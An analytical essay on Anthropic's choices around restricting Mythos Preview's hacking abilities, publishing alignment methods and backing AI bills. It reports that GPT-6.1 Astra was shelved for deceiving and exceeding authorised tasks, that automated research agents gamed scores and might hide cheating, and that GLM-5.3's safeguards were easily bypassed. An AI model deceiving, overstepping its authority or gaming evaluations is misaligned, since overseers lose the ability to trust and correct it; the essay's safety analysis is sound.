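Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model could also write exploits, which turn a flaw into a working attack. It combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

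A company describing its own product has reasons to exaggerate. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did get to evaluate it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a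 well-defended target.

The research group Epoch AI later gathered all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of free use to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

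Anthropic couldn't have read this review in April, but it still helps us judge whether the company's fears were reasonable. The fears about exploits were. If older models could already find plenty of flaws, a model that reliably turned flaws into attacks supplied the ability attackers still lacked.

### What else Anthropic could have done

Anthropic had at least five live alternatives to choose from on April 7, including the one it took.

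| Option | Likely effect on hacking |
|---|---|
| Release the model to everyone at once | Attackers and defenders get it on the same day |
| Release it with the safeguards Anthropic already had | Some attackers fail, but nobody knows how many |
| Give it to selected defenders until better safeguards are ready (the actual choice) | Defenders get a head start |
| Do the same, but wait well beyond June | Defenders get the same head start, and perhaps a little more protection |
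| Give it to nobody | Attackers gain nothing, and defenders find fewer flaws |

Releasing the model immediately looks clearly worse than what Anthropic did, because giving it to attackers and defenders on the same day would have favoured the attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get it installed on every affected machine.

Giving the model to nobody would have wasted the chance to repair software before other companies built similar models. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Anthropic. That figure overstates the protection, because people still have to repair the flaws. In April, Anthropic was keeping the details of many of them secret until they were fixed. But it's hard to see how defenders would have been better off without the model.

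It is harder to compare the actual choice with an April release that had weaker safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5, released in June, passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Perhaps Anthropic could have released a cruder version in April that refused nearly every security question. This would have annoyed customers but given them the model's other abilities two months sooner. Anthropic said in April that it still had to improve its safeguards and wanted to try them first on a less dangerous model. That is a sensible reason to wait, though outsiders can't tell whether the work needed two months.

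The June safeguards also weaken the case for a much longer delay. They blocked most of the public model's hacking ability, so waiting until September would have protected few people from hackers, as long as the safeguards held. The American government apparently had doubts about the release. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to turn the model off for everyone, according to a company statement reposted by Willison (2026). The order didn't explain the security concern in detail. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government ended them 18 days later. Anthropic didn't choose the length of that interruption, so it deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

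The best alternative may have been the same delay with access for more defenders. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), a security researcher worried that restricting the best American models would leave defenders less able to anticipate what was coming. In October Anthropic expanded its programme so that qualifying security professionals could apply for three levels of access. Expanding it earlier would have helped smaller organisations, but each new user might misuse the model or lose control of an account, and vetting thousands of applicants takes time.

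### How long the restriction could matter

Holding a model back protects people only until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. At first, that seemed likely to happen within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was misleading in two ways. First, according to Epoch AI, people had often compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, while the Glasswing partners had a much stronger one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Second, OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5.5 and could block people who misused it.

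A company loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run a copy and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. AISI warned that this gap might not hold after a jump as large as Mythos. In July the British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was still well below the frontier.

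Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that the Chinese company Z.ai would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. On September 29, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. The researchers could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

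How close GLM-5.3 came to the Mythos models depends on the test. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported, show a wider gap with the newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of writing exploits, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-writing tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

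So defenders had a head start of a little under five months, from April 7 to the end of August. That is close to what AISI's estimate implied, and it fits Anthropic's warning in April that such abilities would soon spread. It is enough time to fix a good deal of software, though many organisations take longer to install a fix.

The release of GLM-5.3 also gives a rough idea of what might have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 by October 6. But in November CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had seen a marked rise in attacks since September, with some attackers using cheap open models. The agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.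 This is some evidence that an April release would have been less disastrous than Anthropic feared. However, attackers in April would have faced software that Glasswing hadn't yet helped to repair.

### What the delay cost

Amodei said Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". While Anthropic waited, OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 to customers who might have preferred Mythos, and could improve its next model with less pressure from a stronger competitor.

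The lost sales may have been smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic was short of computing power. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscribers would get Fable 5 for two weeks, then have to pay extra until Anthropic had enough capacity. Mythos Preview was also more than twice as expensive to use as the models released in June. An April release might have attracted few customers at that price, or more than Anthropic could serve, and sales it couldn't have made don't count as a sacrifice.

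The delay also made programmers and scientists who had nothing to do with hacking wait months for a better tool. Anthropic gained publicity, since announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is unusually effective advertising. That doesn't mean it delayed the model for publicity, but any estimate of the losses from the delay should take this gain into account.

### How supporters and critics should judge it

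Someone who believes in the race to the top has to accept that the lost lead hurt safety as well as Anthropic's profits, because the delay let less careful companies catch up. She can still approve of the delay, because it gave defenders several months, and because a lead is of little use to a safety-minded company that never gives up any of it for safety. But she should worry about a delay long enough to leave Anthropic behind.

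There is little evidence that the delay set an example, though she might also argue that it did. OpenAI also reserves its least restricted hacking models for vetted users, but TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* noted that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Z.ai waited two weeks and then gave its model away.

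A person who thinks Anthropic makes the world more dangerous may welcome the loss of its lead, but should also consider who took the lead. If Anthropic's customers bought GPT-5.5 instead, the industry had just as much money and only the leader changed. The announcement may also have led rivals to work faster, even though most of them couldn't use the model.

The supporter and the critic should both prefer what Anthropic did to an immediate release, because they both want fewer successful attacks. They will disagree about how long the delay should have been. Once the safeguards were ready, each further month of delay would have protected few people from hackers but mostly weakened Anthropic, which the supporter would regret and the critic might welcome.

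### Credit for containing a danger you made

Many critics will feel that Anthropic deserves no credit for any of this, because it created the danger and so was obliged to contain it.

Neighbours whose main complaint is that a man bought a tiger would still much rather he locked it up, but their approval of the lock means only that it is better than leaving the door open. Anthropic likewise decided to train Mythos before it decided to delay the release. It attributed the model's hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning, and had seen models improve at hacking for a year, so the ability can't have been a complete surprise. Someone could criticise Anthropic for training the model and still think it chose well in April when it delayed the release.

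The objection does show why the flaws Glasswing found don't prove the world is better off with Anthropic. A supporter who counts those flaws in the company's favour also has to count the risk of creating such a model early. The balance depends on how soon somebody else would have built one and whether they would have given defenders a head start. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, so the wait for a comparable model might have been short. But nobody knows how much Anthropic's going first taught rivals or sped up their work.

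There is also a practical reason to give some credit, since a company that has already built a dangerous model has less reason to hold it back if people will condemn it equally either way. But if people give too much praise, a company could earn admiration by repeatedly building dangerous models and withholding them. People can avoid both problems by praising the restriction as better than the alternatives and judging separately whether the company should have built the model.

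### Development went on

Delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay AI development. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview while the public couldn't, and by June the company had Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking. The delay could even have sped up Anthropic's development if it left more computers free for research, although the lost income would have tended to slow it.

Criminals can't use a model that stays inside Anthropic unless they steal it, so keeping it there deals with most of the danger from hackers. It does much less about the danger that people lose control of an AI system, or that AI helps build its own successors faster than anyone can check them, because both can happen before the model is released.

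A critic who cares mostly about loss of control could therefore add another option to the April list: restrict the release and also stop using the model to develop AI until outsiders have checked it. Anthropic could have done this, though it would have been a considerable sacrifice. This option would have prevented attacks by hackers at least as well as what Anthropic did, and it would probably have been better for keeping control of AI. This is a fair criticism of the delay, but it isn't a reason to prefer an immediate release. It also doesn't show that Anthropic misdescribed the delay, since Amodei said the company was delaying because it needed stronger safeguards against hacking.

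### The first Claude and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic had held back a model before, for a different reason. It wrote in its 2023 *Core views on AI safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

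The main worry in 2022 was that an impressive chatbot would make other companies hurry, and they did after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Holding Claude back can have delayed that rush by several months at most. The decision wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic couldn't have known in the spring what OpenAI would do in the autumn. A supporter of the company may regret this delay more than the Mythos one, since an earlier release might have brought Anthropic the fame and money that ChatGPT brought OpenAI. Someone who fears a race between AI companies should be glad of the extra months, and may think the mistake was releasing Claude in March 2023.

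Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers didn't wait long for a replacement.

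Shelving the model was better than selling it as it was, and a person can agree with that whatever they think of OpenAI. But shelving it dealt with less of the danger than the Mythos restriction did. Mythos was dangerous mainly because of what hackers might do with it, and the restriction kept it from them. A model that deceives people and goes beyond its instructions can also do so on OpenAI's own computers, where staff might give it more freedom than a customer would. To judge how much safer the decision made anyone, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 internally, and whether its engineers corrected the behaviour in GPT-6.2 or only trained the new model to pass the tests.

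## Publishing a method: training techniques that help both safety and capability

A company can't recall a training method once it has published it. By contrast, it can reverse a decision to delay a model, and it can usually switch off a model it has released, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Every rival can use a published method, including rivals the company considers reckless. A method that makes a model better behaved often makes it more useful too, so the same paper can make a competitor's next model safer and help pay for a more dangerous one after that.

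The effects are also harder to trace. A developer can search its records for customers who used a model to write attacks, but nobody records which engineers at other companies read a paper, or what they would have tried if they hadn't read it.

### Two training methods from 2022

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, and may continue a question instead of answering it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such a model into something people can use. In April 2022 Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described Anthropic's version:

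1. People chat with the model, which offers two replies at each turn, and they choose the more helpful one. Other people try to provoke bad behaviour and mark the more harmful reply.
2. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

Small models lost some general ability in this training. The larger ones, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did as well as before or better on nearly every test, and models already trained on code became better at programming. Bai and colleagues concluded that developers had little reason to release a model without such training. The result was good for both safety and companies that wanted to sell assistants.

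In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues published *Constitutional AI*, which replaced human judgments about harm with the model's own. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. It then compares pairs of answers using a short written list of principles, and developers use its choices to train a preference model. The paper used about 183,000 of these comparisons for harmlessness, but still used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

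The resulting assistant was less harmful than earlier ones that were equally helpful, and it usually explained its objections instead of dodging the question. With too much training it became preachy and told people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Both papers admitted that their methods could do harm. The April paper pointed out that a developer who can reward harmless answers can also reward harmful ones by reversing the sign of the reward, as some researchers once did by accident with GPT-2. The December paper warned that its method made it easier to train malicious systems and to release models that few people had examined. A more recent paper, *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argues that governments can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. This is a serious objection to publishing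 the methods, though it is mostly separate from catastrophic risk.

### What Anthropic could have done with them

Anthropic published both methods in detail. It released its helpfulness data with the April paper and its prompts and principles with the December paper. It was still withholding Claude, so rivals could study the methods but not the model. It had at least three other options.

| Option | Effect on the safety of other companies' models | Effect on other companies' speed |
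|---|---|---|
| Publish in full (the actual choice) | Anyone can use the method and look for flaws | Anyone can build a more useful assistant |
| Publish the results without the recipe | Others learn that the goal is reachable but can't check the work | Rich companies work out the recipe after a delay |
| Share the method with selected developers | Only their models improve | Only they gain |
| Withhold everything | Others depend on their own research | Others depend on their own research |

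Withholding the April paper would hardly have slowed the leading rivals. OpenAI had already described InstructGPT, which it trained with human comparisons and reinforcement learning, and Google had described LaMDA, which it trained on human ratings. But OpenAI hadn't trained InstructGPT to be harmless, so a good part of what Anthropic added concerned safety. Publishing the paper in full looks better than the alternatives.

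The April paper also argued that everyone becomes less safe if companies treat alignment as a trade secret, which is a good argument for sharing the method. The paper's claim that nobody could make a case for withholding alignment data, as they could for withholding a model, was less convincing. Data that marks the more harmful of two replies can train a model to write harmful replies, as the paper's remark about reversing the sign implies.

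Constitutional AI is a closer case. It was newer, and it saved developers the cost of collecting fresh human judgments whenever they changed the rules. That makes safety training cheaper, but also commercial products. If Anthropic had shared the method only with OpenAI and Google, it would have helped the companies best placed to race and excluded university researchers who might have found the method's faults. The forum post *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that researchers have to think about who will receive an idea and what those people will do with it, even when the idea is about safety. Full publication was probably still right, but someone who expected rivals to need another two years to find the method could reasonably disagree.

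### Anthropic's rule about what to publish

Three months later, Anthropic set out a policy in its "Core Views" essay and divided its research into three kinds. Capability research aims to make models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic said it usually doesn't publish this work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". "Alignment capabilities" are new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF and Constitutional AI. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work.

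Critics and admirers of Anthropic can both welcome the rule about capability research, since both have reasons not to want every developer to have faster methods. But Anthropic gives up little by following it, because most companies keep their best engineering secret anyway, and Anthropic can still use the research to speed up its own models.

The rule is weakest for methods like RLHF, because it classifies research by its purpose. RLHF made Anthropic's models better at programming, and if an engineer had discovered it while pursuing that goal, the policy would have been to keep it secret. A rival that reads the paper gets the same benefit regardless of why the research was done.

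In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic acknowledged that people dispute whether RLHF is really safety research. It argued that RLHF is, because Constitutional AI and other later work depended on it, and because developers may invest more in safety if they see that it makes models more valuable. The software designer Andy Matuschak found the essay as a whole unpersuasive, and complained in his notes on it that it never explained whether or why other companies would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. RLHF suggests that they will when the work helps them sell a product, but his doubt remains strong for safety methods that only cost money.

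### Christiano's assessment of RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he asked in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) whether that work had done more good than harm. He didn't have to decide whether OpenAI should exist, because he was comparing the actual AI industry with one in which RLHF arrived later.

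He thought researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before they had solved the basic ones. Several more ambitious proposals use the same techniques, including one in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

The main argument against RLHF research was that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied that RLHF added little to companies' income at the time, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it was worth money. He also thought avoiding it would only postpone some progress, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

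A critic in the comments thought ChatGPT proved him wrong. The critic believed that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, since the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

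Christiano thought people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was a free, easy chat program and because they hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. When the critic said he was counting about $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment a year, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion. Christiano estimated that releasing it had brought very capable AI one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go to unusually dangerous research and draw more companies into the field.

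Soon afterwards Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became aggressive towards users. The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't fit to sell, while another participant blamed careless training. Neither could prove much from this, because the claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF was a guess.

They could argue productively without agreeing about OpenAI. Christiano granted that someone could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a very destructive decision, but he still defended the research behind it. He thought a better criticism of people worried about AI safety was that they had helped to train large language models at all.

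Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that it is the main effect anyone has in most of science.

Suppose, for example, that publishing a method gives it to rivals six months early, and that in each of those months better-behaved models reduce catastrophic risk by 0.03 percentage points while faster progress increases it by 0.02. Publishing then lowers the risk by 0.06 points. If the rivals would have found the method after only one month, publishing lowers the risk by 0.01 points. The benefit and the harm shrink together, so publishing matters less but is still a good decision.

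Now suppose someone estimates that faster progress adds 0.04 points of risk a month. Publication would then raise the risk by 0.06 points in the six-month case and 0.01 in the one-month case. The decision matters more the longer rivals would have taken to find the method, but whether it was good depends on the balance between safety and speed. The forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends thinking about RLHF this way. It considers RLHF both an alignment and a capability technique, and takes the real criticism to be that RLHF adds too much speed for the safety it brings.

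The example assumes that rivals would eventually have found the same method. If they would have settled on a cruder one, publishing early could have a lasting benefit, and Christiano did think it was worth steering companies towards something cleaner. Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) makes the general point that whether research is good or bad depends on which other discoveries it makes easier.

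### Agents that search for alignment methods

In August 2026 Anthropic published a tool that automatically looks for new training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

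Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

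The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score over several runs. Proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The agents had an advantage, because their best method came from about 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

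Anthropic released the paper, the tests and the code that runs the agents so that other developers could align their own models. It didn't release Claude Opus 4.8, but anyone can pay to use a capable model. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 an hour for each agent, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of renting chips. A university group or a small company could afford that, but so could a developer who reversed the scoring to make a model more deceptive.

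To some extent, the tool also helps to automate AI research in general. If somebody replaced the tests for deception with tests of programming, the agents would look for ways to make a model a better programmer. The paper also contains advice on organising such agents. In trials on flattery, they did worse when they couldn't read each other's results or an initial survey of the literature, but no worse without the internet. Each trial was a single run, so these results are only suggestive, but they would interest anyone automating any kind of research.

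Frontier developers probably gained little from it. Anthropic staff and fellows had already released a similar agent in March, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes using that agent to reduce flattery, political bias and other failures. The largest companies also have their own systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Half an hour of training on a small model is also very different from the experiments that produce a frontier model.

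Anthropic could have published the training methods that the agents found and kept the agents' code private. That would have given developers of small models some fixes without giving anyone a general research tool. But outsiders couldn't have checked the results as easily or looked for fixes to other problems, and a similar tool was already public. Publishing everything was probably the best option in August.

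It's harder to say whether Anthropic should do this research at all. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic presents this as a step towards models that align their own successors. If alignment training slows down the next model, automating it will make that model arrive sooner.

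Someone who thinks AI will soon do most AI research anyway will want alignment research to speed up too, but someone who thinks the slowness of human researchers is one of the few things still holding AI development back won't. Automating research could also create false confidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research can produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results cover only problems researchers can already measure. Their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but they warn that an agent more determined to win might hide its cheating better.

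*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes a project to improve models' reasoning on questions without a measurable answer, in fields like philosophy. Its organisers expect this to help safety research more than capability research. If they succeed, they will have to decide whether to publish, and their expectation will be difficult to test.

### The same beliefs behind both verdicts

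People who judge these publications have to estimate many of the same things as people who judge whether Anthropic should exist.

| Belief | Publishing a useful safety method | Anthropic's existence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress adds a lot of risk | Looks worse | Looks worse |
| Today's safety methods will still work on much more capable AI | Looks better | Looks better |
| Other companies adopt safety methods they read about | Looks better | Looks better |
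| Other companies would soon have done the same thing | Matters less, for good or ill | Adds less to the race, but may still improve safety |

The critic of Anthropic's founding who gave its safety research almost no weight would therefore object to nearly all of these papers, because that critic would count only the faster capability progress. Someone who believes in the race to the top would approve of most of them. Judgments about publication are therefore more likely than the judgment about restricting Mythos to depend on whether someone thinks Anthropic should exist.

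The last row of the table shows one way the verdicts can differ. A published method improves safety and speeds up capability together, so if a rival would have found it a month later, publishing it had little effect on either. But a company's contributions to safety and capability can be replaced separately. Other firms might easily have replaced Anthropic's models but not its safety research, in which case its existence did more good than harm. Or they might have replaced neither. Someone can believe that rivals would soon have found RLHF without taking a view on whether they would have replaced Anthropic's models or its safety research.

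People can also settle some of the facts without settling the larger argument. They can read InstructGPT to see how much of the April 2022 paper was new, and compare the August tool with the March one to see how much the later one added. A critic who fears the race has little reason to object to another paper about a method that was already mostly public. The two sides are more likely to disagree about a method that is new, cheap and profitable, because they then have to estimate how much harm a month of extra speed would do.

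## Backing a bill: Anthropic's record on AI legislation

An AI company can affect legislation only by changing what a bill contains or how likely it is to pass. Judging its stance therefore requires estimating how much good the bill would do and how much the company's support or opposition affected the result. Backing an excellent bill achieves very little if the bill would have passed or failed anyway.

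Most of the argument about Anthropic's lobbying concerns two California bills, one New York bill and a federal bill that the company drafted. Amodei defended the whole record in a long post on X in December 2026. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes a translation of the post.

### SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. According to Telecom Live's *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs*, the bill required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop, and a method for turning them off. Developers also had to write a safety plan. In the original version, the state could sue a developer for large penalties over a poor plan even if nobody had been hurt.

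*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Most of the industry disliked the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent him letters of concern, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead.

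On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers for actual catastrophes rather than decide in advance which precautions they should take. It argued that nobody knew the best precautions yet. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. Anthropic also opposed a new state agency to oversee developers, and wanted to let the attorney general sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent.

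Wiener accepted many of these changes. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quoted him calling the accepted amendments "very reasonable" and reported that the bill now gave the state less power over AI labs. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had asked for. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it wasn't certain. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

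Anthropic could have opposed the bill, said nothing, supported the original, or supported the amended version without hedging. Whether it was right to ask for amendments depends on how likely the original was to become law. Suppose the original would have cut catastrophic risk by 1 percentage point, and the amended bill would have cut it by 0.6 points and had a 20% chance of becoming law. If the original had a 5% chance, the amendments raised the expected cut in risk from 0.05 points to 0.12. But if the original had a 15% chance, they lowered it from 0.15 points to 0.12.

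Amodei is fairly sure that the original bill never had a chance. In his account, it would fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and all of them hated it far more than ordinary legislation. Anthropic, with about 500 staff, didn't yet count as large. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted alternatives himself, and tried to get other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks he nearly succeeded, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict.

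The veto partly supports him, since a governor who rejected the weaker bill would hardly have signed the stronger one. It also suggests that the amendments achieved very little. None of them dealt with Newsom's objection, and they didn't win over the other opponents. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter but still found "substantial problems" with the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto a day after Anthropic's letter to Newsom (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

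Samin, the forum writer who tells people not to do capability work at Anthropic, says the company lobbied hard to weaken the bill and also tried to kill it. By his count, the legislature fully granted five of Anthropic's requests, partly granted three and refused only one, so "halfway" understated how much the company had won. He also points out that letters of support in Sacramento are supposed to state their position in the subject line. Anthropic's July letter did ("SUPPORT IF AMENDED"), but the August letter's subject line had only the bill's number and Wiener's name, so Samin thinks the governor's staff wouldn't have counted it as support. Amodei says he also called Newsom to repeat the company's position.

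The letters show that Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, which nobody disputes, but not that it wanted no bill. If it had wanted none, it could easily have joined the other companies in opposing SB 1047, and Amodei says one investor threatened Anthropic to make it do so. Samin's best evidence of an attempt to kill the bill is that some of the proposed amendments would have brought in more legislative committees, each with a chance to stop it. That was a real risk to the bill, but it could also have been a side effect of wanting many changes.

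The August letter is easier to judge. If Anthropic thought the bill would probably do more good than harm, it would have been better to say it supported the bill and then list its doubts, though this probably wouldn't have prevented the veto.

Amodei also thinks safety advocates helped create the anti-regulation coalition that shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026, by pushing a bill that was too strong and making it a partisan fight on social media. If he's right, pressing for the original bill did harm that isn't counted in the arithmetic above. But investors like Andreessen Horowitz would probably have fought most bills of this kind, so it's hard to say how much smaller the coalition would otherwise have been.

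### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't mandate specific precautions.

Anthropic endorsed it that September. The company said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued SB 1047. Newsom signed the bill three weeks later.

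Endorsing SB 53 was clearly better than opposing it or staying silent, at least for anyone who thinks the law does some good. The endorsement may not have changed much by itself. Amodei says the bill's author had to make compromises until at least one other large AI company was willing to be neutral, which implies that Anthropic's support wasn't enough. Still, it's harder for a company to tell a governor that no developer could accept a law when one of its main competitors has asked for it.

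People disagree more about whether Anthropic should have pressed for a stronger law, and about whether it did. In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor" in what passed. In December he added that the company had earlier written a stronger draft, and that this draft was one of the bill's sources.

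Amodei's public statements from 2025 fit this claim only loosely. In 2023 he told the Senate that the law should require testing and audits of advanced models, but in 2025 he wrote that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency. His claim is consistent with that later position if Anthropic's stronger draft asked for more disclosure. If the draft asked for compulsory audits, the company's private request conflicted with his public advice. Anthropic could show which it was by publishing the draft. Until then, his claim is somewhat credible because he made it in public, where Wiener's office could contradict him.

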